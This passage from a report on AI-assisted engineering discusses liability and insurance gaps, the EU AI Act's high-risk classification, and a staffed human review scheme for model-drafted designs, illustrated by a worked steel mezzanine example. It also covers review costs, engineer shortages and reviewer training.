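A firm can be liable for an AI error and have no insurance for it. Legal 500's *Addressing The AI Liability Gap In Construction Contracts* (2026) reports that many property and casualty insurers have issued standard exclusions that remove cover for AI-related claims, effective in policies renewing from 1 January 2026. If a model had written the calculation for the slab with half its steel, and such an exclusion had applied, the designers might have had to pay for the repair themselves.

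The article doesn't say how many engineers' policies contain such an exclusion. Design errors usually come under professional liability insurance, which is separate from the general liability policy that covers accidents such as a visitor's fall. The article therefore advises requiring AI users to confirm in writing whether either policy excludes or limits AI claims. It also suggests contract terms that require human review, a label on any document containing AI output, and compensation from the AI user for losses the AI causes. The NSPE board didn't find a duty to disclose in professional ethics, but a labelling clause would create one.

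Insurers are also asking design firms how they check AI-assisted work, according to Legal 500's *Reasonable Control* (2026). The article, which is about architects, gives the example of a fire-safety study that cites a building-code provision absent from the adopted edition. The architect seals the drawings without reading the provision because nobody was assigned to trace it. A record of who checked each source, and against which edition, would have exposed the gap before the drawings went out. It would also help a careful firm in a dispute, where the firm might otherwise have to rely on staff's memories.

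### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. For physical safety, that classification depends mainly on whether the AI is a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, defines a safety component as a part of a product or AI system that is meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure endangers them. AI meant only to assist users, improve performance or automate a task doesn't perform a safety function.

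A safety component can be high-risk if it helps run critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the supply of water, gas or electricity. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a lift, that EU law lists and that needs an outside safety assessment.

| Use of AI | Probable status | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps a gas network within safe pressure limits | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
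| Stops a lift from moving with its doors open | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Stops a factory press when it detects a hand | Equivalent duties under machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |
| Drafts a beam calculation or plans stock orders | Not high-risk | – |

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, with an extra year for AI in products. EU lawmakers postponed them mainly because the technical standards were late. Machinery is now regulated separately. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the European Commission must write the AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027. If a maker has lawfully sold one unit of a system before that system's deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly.

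The last row of the table is the least certain. A wrong beam calculation can endanger people, but the program that drafted it isn't a component of the building, and buildings aren't on the list of products. The Act's high-risk rules therefore probably don't cover most of the drafting discussed so far.

Where those rules do apply, the European Commission's *Article 14* requires makers to design the system so that the people overseeing it can spot anomalies, interpret its output correctly, override it, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. But a reviewer who knows about automation bias can still miss a wrong row on page 60, and Article 14 doesn't set a minimum rate for catching errors. The Act separately requires organisations that use high-risk AI to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but these overseers don't have to be licensed engineers.

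One duty under the Act does apply to an ordinary engineering office in the EU. Any organisation that uses AI professionally must take steps to support its staff's understanding of AI, taking into account their technical knowledge and experience. The July amendment made it explicit that the organisation doesn't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding.

### Work that needs no engineer's seal

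Nobody needs an engineering licence to decide when to reorder pump seals or how to load a container. Running out of seals usually leads to a commercial dispute. When a supply plan could hurt someone, other laws apply, and they mostly put the duty on a company rather than a licensed individual.

For sea transport, an international treaty requires the shipper to declare the verified total weight of every packed container. The container with the off-centre machine could pass this check, because its total weight may be correct. A separate code of practice gives advice on spreading the load, but it isn't binding everywhere. Rules for dangerous goods are stricter. Whoever packs them into a container for a sea voyage must sign a certificate stating, among other things, that goods which must be kept apart are not packed together. Someone would therefore have to sign for the shipment with an oxidizer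 and a flammable liquid, and that person needs training in dangerous goods but not an engineering licence.

On land, US employers must keep workplaces free of recognized hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. An employer still has that duty when a warehouse manager follows a model's plan to stack damp boxes three high. The maker of a conveyor or warehouse robot must also meet product safety law, even if a model wrote the hazard analysis.

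One US workplace rule comes close to the proposal for hands-on reviewers. For processes that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals, a team must do the hazard analysis. At least one member must be an employee with experience and knowledge of that particular process, and another must know the analysis method. The operator who knows that the valve takes 60 turns would be on the team, but would help do the analysis rather than read it afterwards.

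## Which review roles are needed, and how can they be staffed?

The table divides a review into five roles according to the errors each can catch, since a reviewer who understands beam bending may not know what a pallet weighs. On a small job, one person can fill several roles, but the independent checker should have had no part in the design.

| Role | Error to catch | Receives | Does before seeing the model's answer | Records |
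|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data checker | A wrong or outdated input | The list of inputs, without results | Measures, weighs or counts the real thing | Each value, its source and the date |
| Domain expert | A wrong assumption or load path | The request, the site drawings and the confirmed inputs | Sketches the load path and estimates the main results | The sketch, the estimates and the reason for any large difference from the model's results |
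| Independent checker | A wrong calculation | The proposed design and the agreed loads | Calculates the results with separate working and tools | Both sets of results and the reason for any difference |
| Operator or tradesperson | A design that nobody can build or run | The site layout and a description of the task | Explains how they would do the job | Any step that won't work, and why |
| Release manager | Work that starts while a serious question is open | The other four records | Sets the conditions for starting | The decision, the date and any open questions |

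For a structural design, the domain expert traces the load path, which is the route a load takes through the structure to the ground. If the model has written a hazard analysis, the expert lists the hazards. For a supply plan, they trace the stock from supplier to shelf.

The independent checker should see the proposed design but not the calculations behind it. Under National Highways' *Technical approval of highway structures* (2025), a UK standard that has since been superseded, designers and checkers were not allowed to exchange calculation sheets, but they could consult each other to make sure their results were comparable. A checker who hears the designer's result early may adjust their own towards it, so it would be safer for them to record their result before consulting the designer.

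The release manager needs the power to stop the work, and a bonus for finishing early would give them a reason not to use it. The highways standard gives this power to an approval authority outside the design team. If a designer and checker can't settle a disagreement, they must tell the authority immediately. Construction can't begin until the authority accepts the design certificates, and the public normally can't use the structure until the authority accepts another certificate for the finished work.

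CITB's *Temporary works design and checks certificate*, a form from the UK's construction training board, already has separate parts for the designer and the checker to sign. A form for AI-assisted work could add a part for each of the other roles and record when each person opened the model's draft. An outside assessor could then see whether the reviewer made their own estimate before opening the draft.

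### Why one reviewer rarely suffices

Siddique divides competence in safety engineering into five dimensions. They apply just as well to a warehouse mezzanine, a raised floor that adds storage space.

| Dimension | What it covers | Question about the mezzanine |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | How the parts work and how failures spread | Can the beam under each rack leg carry it? |
| Standards | The rules and the approval process | Which design loads apply? |
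| Operational experience | How systems fail in practice | Do crews overload the racks before Christmas? |
| Context | How the setting changes the severity of a failure | Do people work under the floor? |
| Judgement | A sense of risk, learned by comparing predictions with outcomes | Is the remaining doubt small enough to start building? |

A structural engineer can probably answer the questions about beams and design loads, but the warehouse manager is more likely to know about overloaded racks and people working underneath. Siddique accepts that some engineers become strong in most of the dimensions over a long career, but argues that a firm can't plan its work around finding them.

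Siddique also argues that giving a model more documents won't fix its weakness in experience, context and judgement, because that weakness is not mainly a lack of information. This is plausible for judgement but too strong for context, since a prompt can include facts such as whether people work under the floor. The five dimensions are useful for finding gaps in a team, but Siddique doesn't measure them, and they can't show how many errors a second reviewer would catch.

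### A mezzanine for heavy racking

Suppose a warehouse manager asks for a steel mezzanine to hold pallet racking, and a model drafts the design. In the US, the engineer who will seal the design must direct the work from the start, so they agree to the brief before the model begins. The reviewers then do their own work before opening the draft.

The data checker weighs the heaviest pallets, which come to 1 tonne each, and drills a small core from the ground slab to measure its thickness. The logistics reviewer, who runs the warehouse floor, writes down three facts missing from the request: a powered truck will carry pallets along the mezzanine, people will pick orders underneath, and the staff rearrange the racks every autumn.

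The structural reviewer starts with the racks. Each bay is 2.7 metres wide and holds six pallets weighing about 60 kilonewtons in total. A frame with two legs stands between each pair of neighbouring bays and carries half the load of each bay, so each leg presses down with a force of P = 30 kilonewtons.

The model's draft allows for 7.5 kilonewtons on every square metre. This looks generous, because a bay and its share of the aisle take up 2.7 × 3.5 = 9.45 square metres, and 60 kilonewtons spread over that area is only 6.3 per square metre. But the load reaches the floor through the legs. The floor beams span L = 3.5 metres and lie 1.35 metres apart, so a rack frame stands on every second beam, with each leg a = 1.2 metres from the nearer end. The largest bending moments are:

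| | Calculation | Largest moment |
|---|---|---|
| Model's draft | wL²/8, with w = 7.5 × 1.35 | 15.5 kNm |
| Beam under a rack frame | Pa = 30 × 1.2 | 36 kNm |

Even without the truck's load, the beam under the frame has to resist 2.3 times the moment given in the draft. Comparing the total load with the total force at the supports would not reveal this, because the floor as a whole carries less load than the draft assumes.

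Putting a stronger beam under each frame, the obvious repair, may not be enough, because the staff move the racks every autumn. If they shift the racks by 1.35 metres, every frame will stand on one of the weaker beams. The firm must therefore make all the beams strong enough or fix the racks in place. Only the logistics reviewer knew that the racks move, and he or she didn't know that this affected whether the beams were strong enough.

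The load path continues down to the ground slab. STRUCTURE magazine's *Design of Slab on Grade for Rack Loads* has a lookup tool that gives a slab's capacity as a pallet weight, based on slab thickness and local earthquake risk. The tool covers racks that stand on the slab, so it doesn't apply here. If there is a post every 5.4 metres along each main beam, an inner post carries two bays, or 120 kilonewtons. That is four times the load from a rack leg, so the posts may need their own foundations.

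The independent checker then analyses the revised design using the drawings and the agreed loads. The installer might point out that a sprinkler pipe blocks the route for lifting the main beams into place, and a truck driver might say that the end of the aisle is too tight to turn in.

The release manager can approve the steel order once the reviewers have resolved their disagreements. The manager can approve loading the floor only after someone has checked the finished work against the drawings and put up notices stating the permitted loads.

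The Government of Jersey's *Mezzanine Type Storage floors* (2023) covers storage floors designed for less than the standard load. The owner needs a management document and loading notices, and the application must state the floor's use and its design loads, both spread out and concentrated at a point. A notice that gave only the spread load of 7.5 kilonewtons per square metre would have seemed to permit the racks that overload the original design.

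### How much checking a job needs

A shelf label or a routine order of pump seals doesn't need a full review team. Engineers Europe recommends matching the checks to the possible harm. A basic review is enough for tidying up text. A competent engineer should compare a technical summary with known data or standards. Work that influences a design decision or a safety-critical part needs formal verification and validation, a link from each result to its source, and an independent review.

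For the depth of the check itself, IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate*, a form from the Institution of Structural Engineers, has four levels:

- a process check, to confirm that the designer did all the necessary analysis
- spot checks on key parts whose failure could threaten life or cause a critical structural failure
- a basic check for failures that could cause collapse or major damage
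- a full check of every element in detail

These spot checks are better than the random ones discussed earlier because the checker picks the parts where an error would do the most harm.

Even a light check should cover the assumptions thoroughly. SER Ltd runs a certification scheme for building structures in Scotland. In a simple check under its rules, people who didn't prepare the calculations look at only a sample of them but examine the loading and stability assumptions in detail. This suits AI-assisted work because, once a solver does the arithmetic, the main remaining risk is wrong inputs.

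Consequence isn't the only thing to consider. Dundar (2026), in *Checking regime for permanent building works*, also includes the level of design supervision in guidance on choosing a category of check. A firm using language models should add novelty, since past results say less about an unfamiliar job. One way to combine novelty with consequence is:

| | Familiar job | New kind of job, or new model |
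|---|---|---|
| Mistake is cheap to undo | Data checker | Data checker and domain expert |
| Mistake could hurt someone | All five roles, with a checker who may work for the same firm | All five roles, with a checker from another firm |

A changed model should be treated as new even if the job is familiar, because earlier results may not carry over. The sudden drop in how often Claude Opus 5 rejected flawed mechanics problems is an example.

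### Does review cancel the time saved?

Liang and Sin want their HAZOP system to move engineers' effort from drafting to critical review. If a 200-row worksheet takes the system 20 minutes to write and a reviewer ten hours to check, then in a 40-hour week the system could write 120 worksheets and one reviewer could check four.

Whether the draft saves time overall depends mainly on how many rows are wrong. Suppose engineers need 8 minutes to write a row by hand and 10 minutes to replace a wrong one, and spend two hours listing hazards before they open the draft. If q is the share of wrong rows, the work takes:

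| | Time for 200 rows |
|---|---|
| Written by hand | 200 × 8 min ≈ 27 hours |
| Reviewed, q = 10% | 200 × 3 min + 20 × 10 min + 2 hours ≈ 15 hours |
| Reviewed, q = 63% | 200 × 3 min + 126 × 10 min + 2 hours = 33 hours |

With these times, the draft saves work only if fewer than 44 per cent of its rows are wrong. In the HAZOP test by Lee and colleagues, even the best model got about 63 per cent of its scenarios wrong. Those models were old, and the times here are invented, so a firm should measure its own error rate and times. It should also count the people involved, because a team normally carries out a HAZOP together, and replacing five people with one reviewer would save a lot of staff time even if the model contributed nothing.

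Review takes less work when engineers catch errors before they spread. *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to Reliable Hazard Identification* describes a three-phase tool from Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute. An engineer describes the system in a few lines, the tool turns this into a list of requirements, and the engineer corrects the list. The tool suggests hazards only after that correction, and the engineer prunes and refines them before the tool suggests how serious each one is. If the tool gets a valve's function wrong, the engineer can fix one line in the requirements instead of every later entry that mentions the valve.

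SafeTRANS's summary reports that this approach took less expert effort than traditional workshops in a limited manufacturing case, though it gives no figures. The resulting hazard list was less complete than one written by experts alone, so some of the reduction in effort may have come from finding fewer hazards.

The best measurements of review load come from software, so they apply here only by analogy. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling their output with AI. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues usually review. After ten months, output per developer was close to the target, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many requests. Automated review came to cover more changes than human review did, and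 people increasingly approved changes without comment.

The share of changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and so did later fixes. With output up, the total number undone would still have risen, but the flat share is some evidence that thinner review didn't make individual changes worse. Some faults may not have surfaced yet. Thinner review would be more dangerous in an engineering firm, because a builder can't undo a bad slab within minutes, as a software company often can with a bad change.

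Another study, cited in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), found that the extra review cancelled out the gain in output. Some companies have responded by dropping human review, which an engineer who has to seal a design can't do. The software firm StrongDM, for example, tells its agents that people must not review the code.

### Finding enough reviewers

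The US already loses more engineers than it gains. *5 Numbers That Explain America's Engineering Shortage* (Jain, 2026) reports that about 184,000 engineers retired or left the profession in 2022, while 166,000 graduates joined the workforce. These figures come from the research arm of the engineering firms' trade association, which has an interest in the subject. The gap of 18,000 also understates the shortage of reviewers, because new graduates can't check a mezzanine design, as an engineer leaving after 30 years might be able to.

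Policy accounts for part of the shortage. Jain also reports that 91 per cent of 40,606 international students who earned US engineering degrees were forced to leave. Keeping half of those roughly 37,000 people would fill a gap of 18,000.

Structural engineers in the US also have a licensing problem. STRUCTURE magazine's *The SE Profession Is at a Critical Juncture* describes trouble with the new computer-based version of an exam required for a structural engineering licence, and expresses hope that changes planned for spring 2026 will raise pass rates. In Ireland, engineering employers say filling a post takes three to six months, according to Irish Tech News' *Skills shortages risk housing and infrastructure*. None of these figures measures how many licensed engineers have time to review a model's work.

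*Engineering Firms Have More Work Than People*, in the trade magazine Engineering Inc., says that AI can speed up document review and compliance checks, which would leave engineers more time for judgement. This is plausible for clerical work, such as finding the right clause or comparing two versions of a drawing. An independent checker is still needed, though. The Institution of Structural Engineers says that firms can't currently rely on language models for that role.

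Dividing the roles also reduces the hours needed from licensed engineers, who are scarce. Suppose the mezzanine review takes 14 hours, including 4 to measure the site and 1 for the operators' comments. If a technician and warehouse staff do those 5 hours of work, the licensed engineers need to spend only 9. The structural reviewer should list what the technician needs to measure.

### Where future reviewers will get their experience

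Junior engineers have traditionally learned by doing routine calculations and having a senior colleague correct them. If models take over those calculations, a firm may save money for years before it notices that nobody is ready to review the models' work.

Suppose a firm has ten reviewers who each do the job for 20 years, so one leaves every two years. Training a replacement takes ten years, and half of all trainees leave before they finish. To keep ten reviewers, the firm has to hire one graduate a year. If it stops hiring for five years because a model does the junior work, nothing seems wrong for the first ten years. Over the next five years, no new reviewers finish their training, and the firm loses two or three of its ten.

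There is little direct evidence on skill loss among engineers. He et al. cite research on coding which found that experienced developers are better at checking AI output, that access to AI widens this gap, and that prolonged reliance on AI can erode the skill. Writing code is fairly similar to writing a calculation, so these findings may be relevant to engineers. But a structural engineer's judgement also depends on knowledge of materials and sites, and it could decline at quite a different rate.

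Siddique's account suggests that reading finished drafts won't replace the lost practice. In that view, people gain experience and judgement by making predictions and finding out what happened. A trainee who only approves a model's column sizes makes no predictions, but one who first writes down an expected size learns something from every difference between that size and the model's.

Models can also help train reviewers. A model can write many practice designs, and a teacher can plant an error in each, such as a calculation that treats a cantilever as a beam on two supports. Trainees learn within minutes whether they caught the error, whereas a mistake in a real building may go unnoticed for decades. A solver or an engineer should confirm the answers, because the model could teach the same wrong rule to every trainee.

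Evidence from universities is encouraging but weak. *Scaffolding the Transition from Student to Engineer* (Monroe, Scheideler and Diamond, 2026) describes a Dartmouth design course with about 120 students in 24 teams. Students asked an AI tool what could go wrong with their projects, then compared its list with their own analysis. One team learned of relevant medical-device standards this way and confirmed them in a library database. Several others found that the tool had invented standards, and one team put safety tasks in its plan that were impossible on its budget. One student concluded that they had to know enough to check the tool's output.

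The teachers returned several midterm reports that contained unchecked AI output and found none in the final reports. The students may have become better at checking AI output or at hiding that they hadn't checked it. In a later survey, most respondents agreed with positive statements about their use of AI, but only 79 of the 121 students responded. There was no comparison group, so the results can't show that this course taught checking better than an ordinary one.

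Clayton (2026), in *Exploring the Promise and Potential Pitfalls of AI in Structural Engineering*, reports on a class of about 24 students. In one scenario they could discuss, a senior engineer suspects that a junior used AI for a design, although every size looks reasonable. Clayton concludes that students have to stop treating AI as the expert and become the expert who checks it. The students said the activity made them more aware of AI's uses and problems, but the study did not test whether they could find an error in such a design.

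Engineers Europe describes a smaller advantage, seen in a class of non-engineers at Dublin City University. Students criticised text more honestly when ChatGPT had written it than when another student had. At first they found it hard to judge the quality of AI text, but they improved by reading it closely and discussing it. Trainee engineers might likewise find it easier to criticise a model's calculation than a senior colleague's.

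A stronger study would randomly assign trainees to do calculations by hand, review a model's calculations, or make their own estimates before reviewing the model's work. Six months later, all three groups would look for planted errors without AI. If the trainees who estimated first did as well as those who calculated by hand, firms could let models do more of the junior work with less risk to their supply of reviewers.

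Until someone runs such a study, firms can use the review roles as training. A graduate can go to the site to measure the slab and weigh the pallets, and can recalculate the beams alongside the licensed checker who signs. If the graduate takes 12 hours over a check that takes an experienced engineer 6, the firm loses some of the time that the model saved. *Structural Engineering Report Explores the Future of AI Adoption, Workforce and Teams*, from the US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), gives firms a reason to accept the lost time. It describes staff development as a matter of capacity and risk, and says that it requires mentoring.
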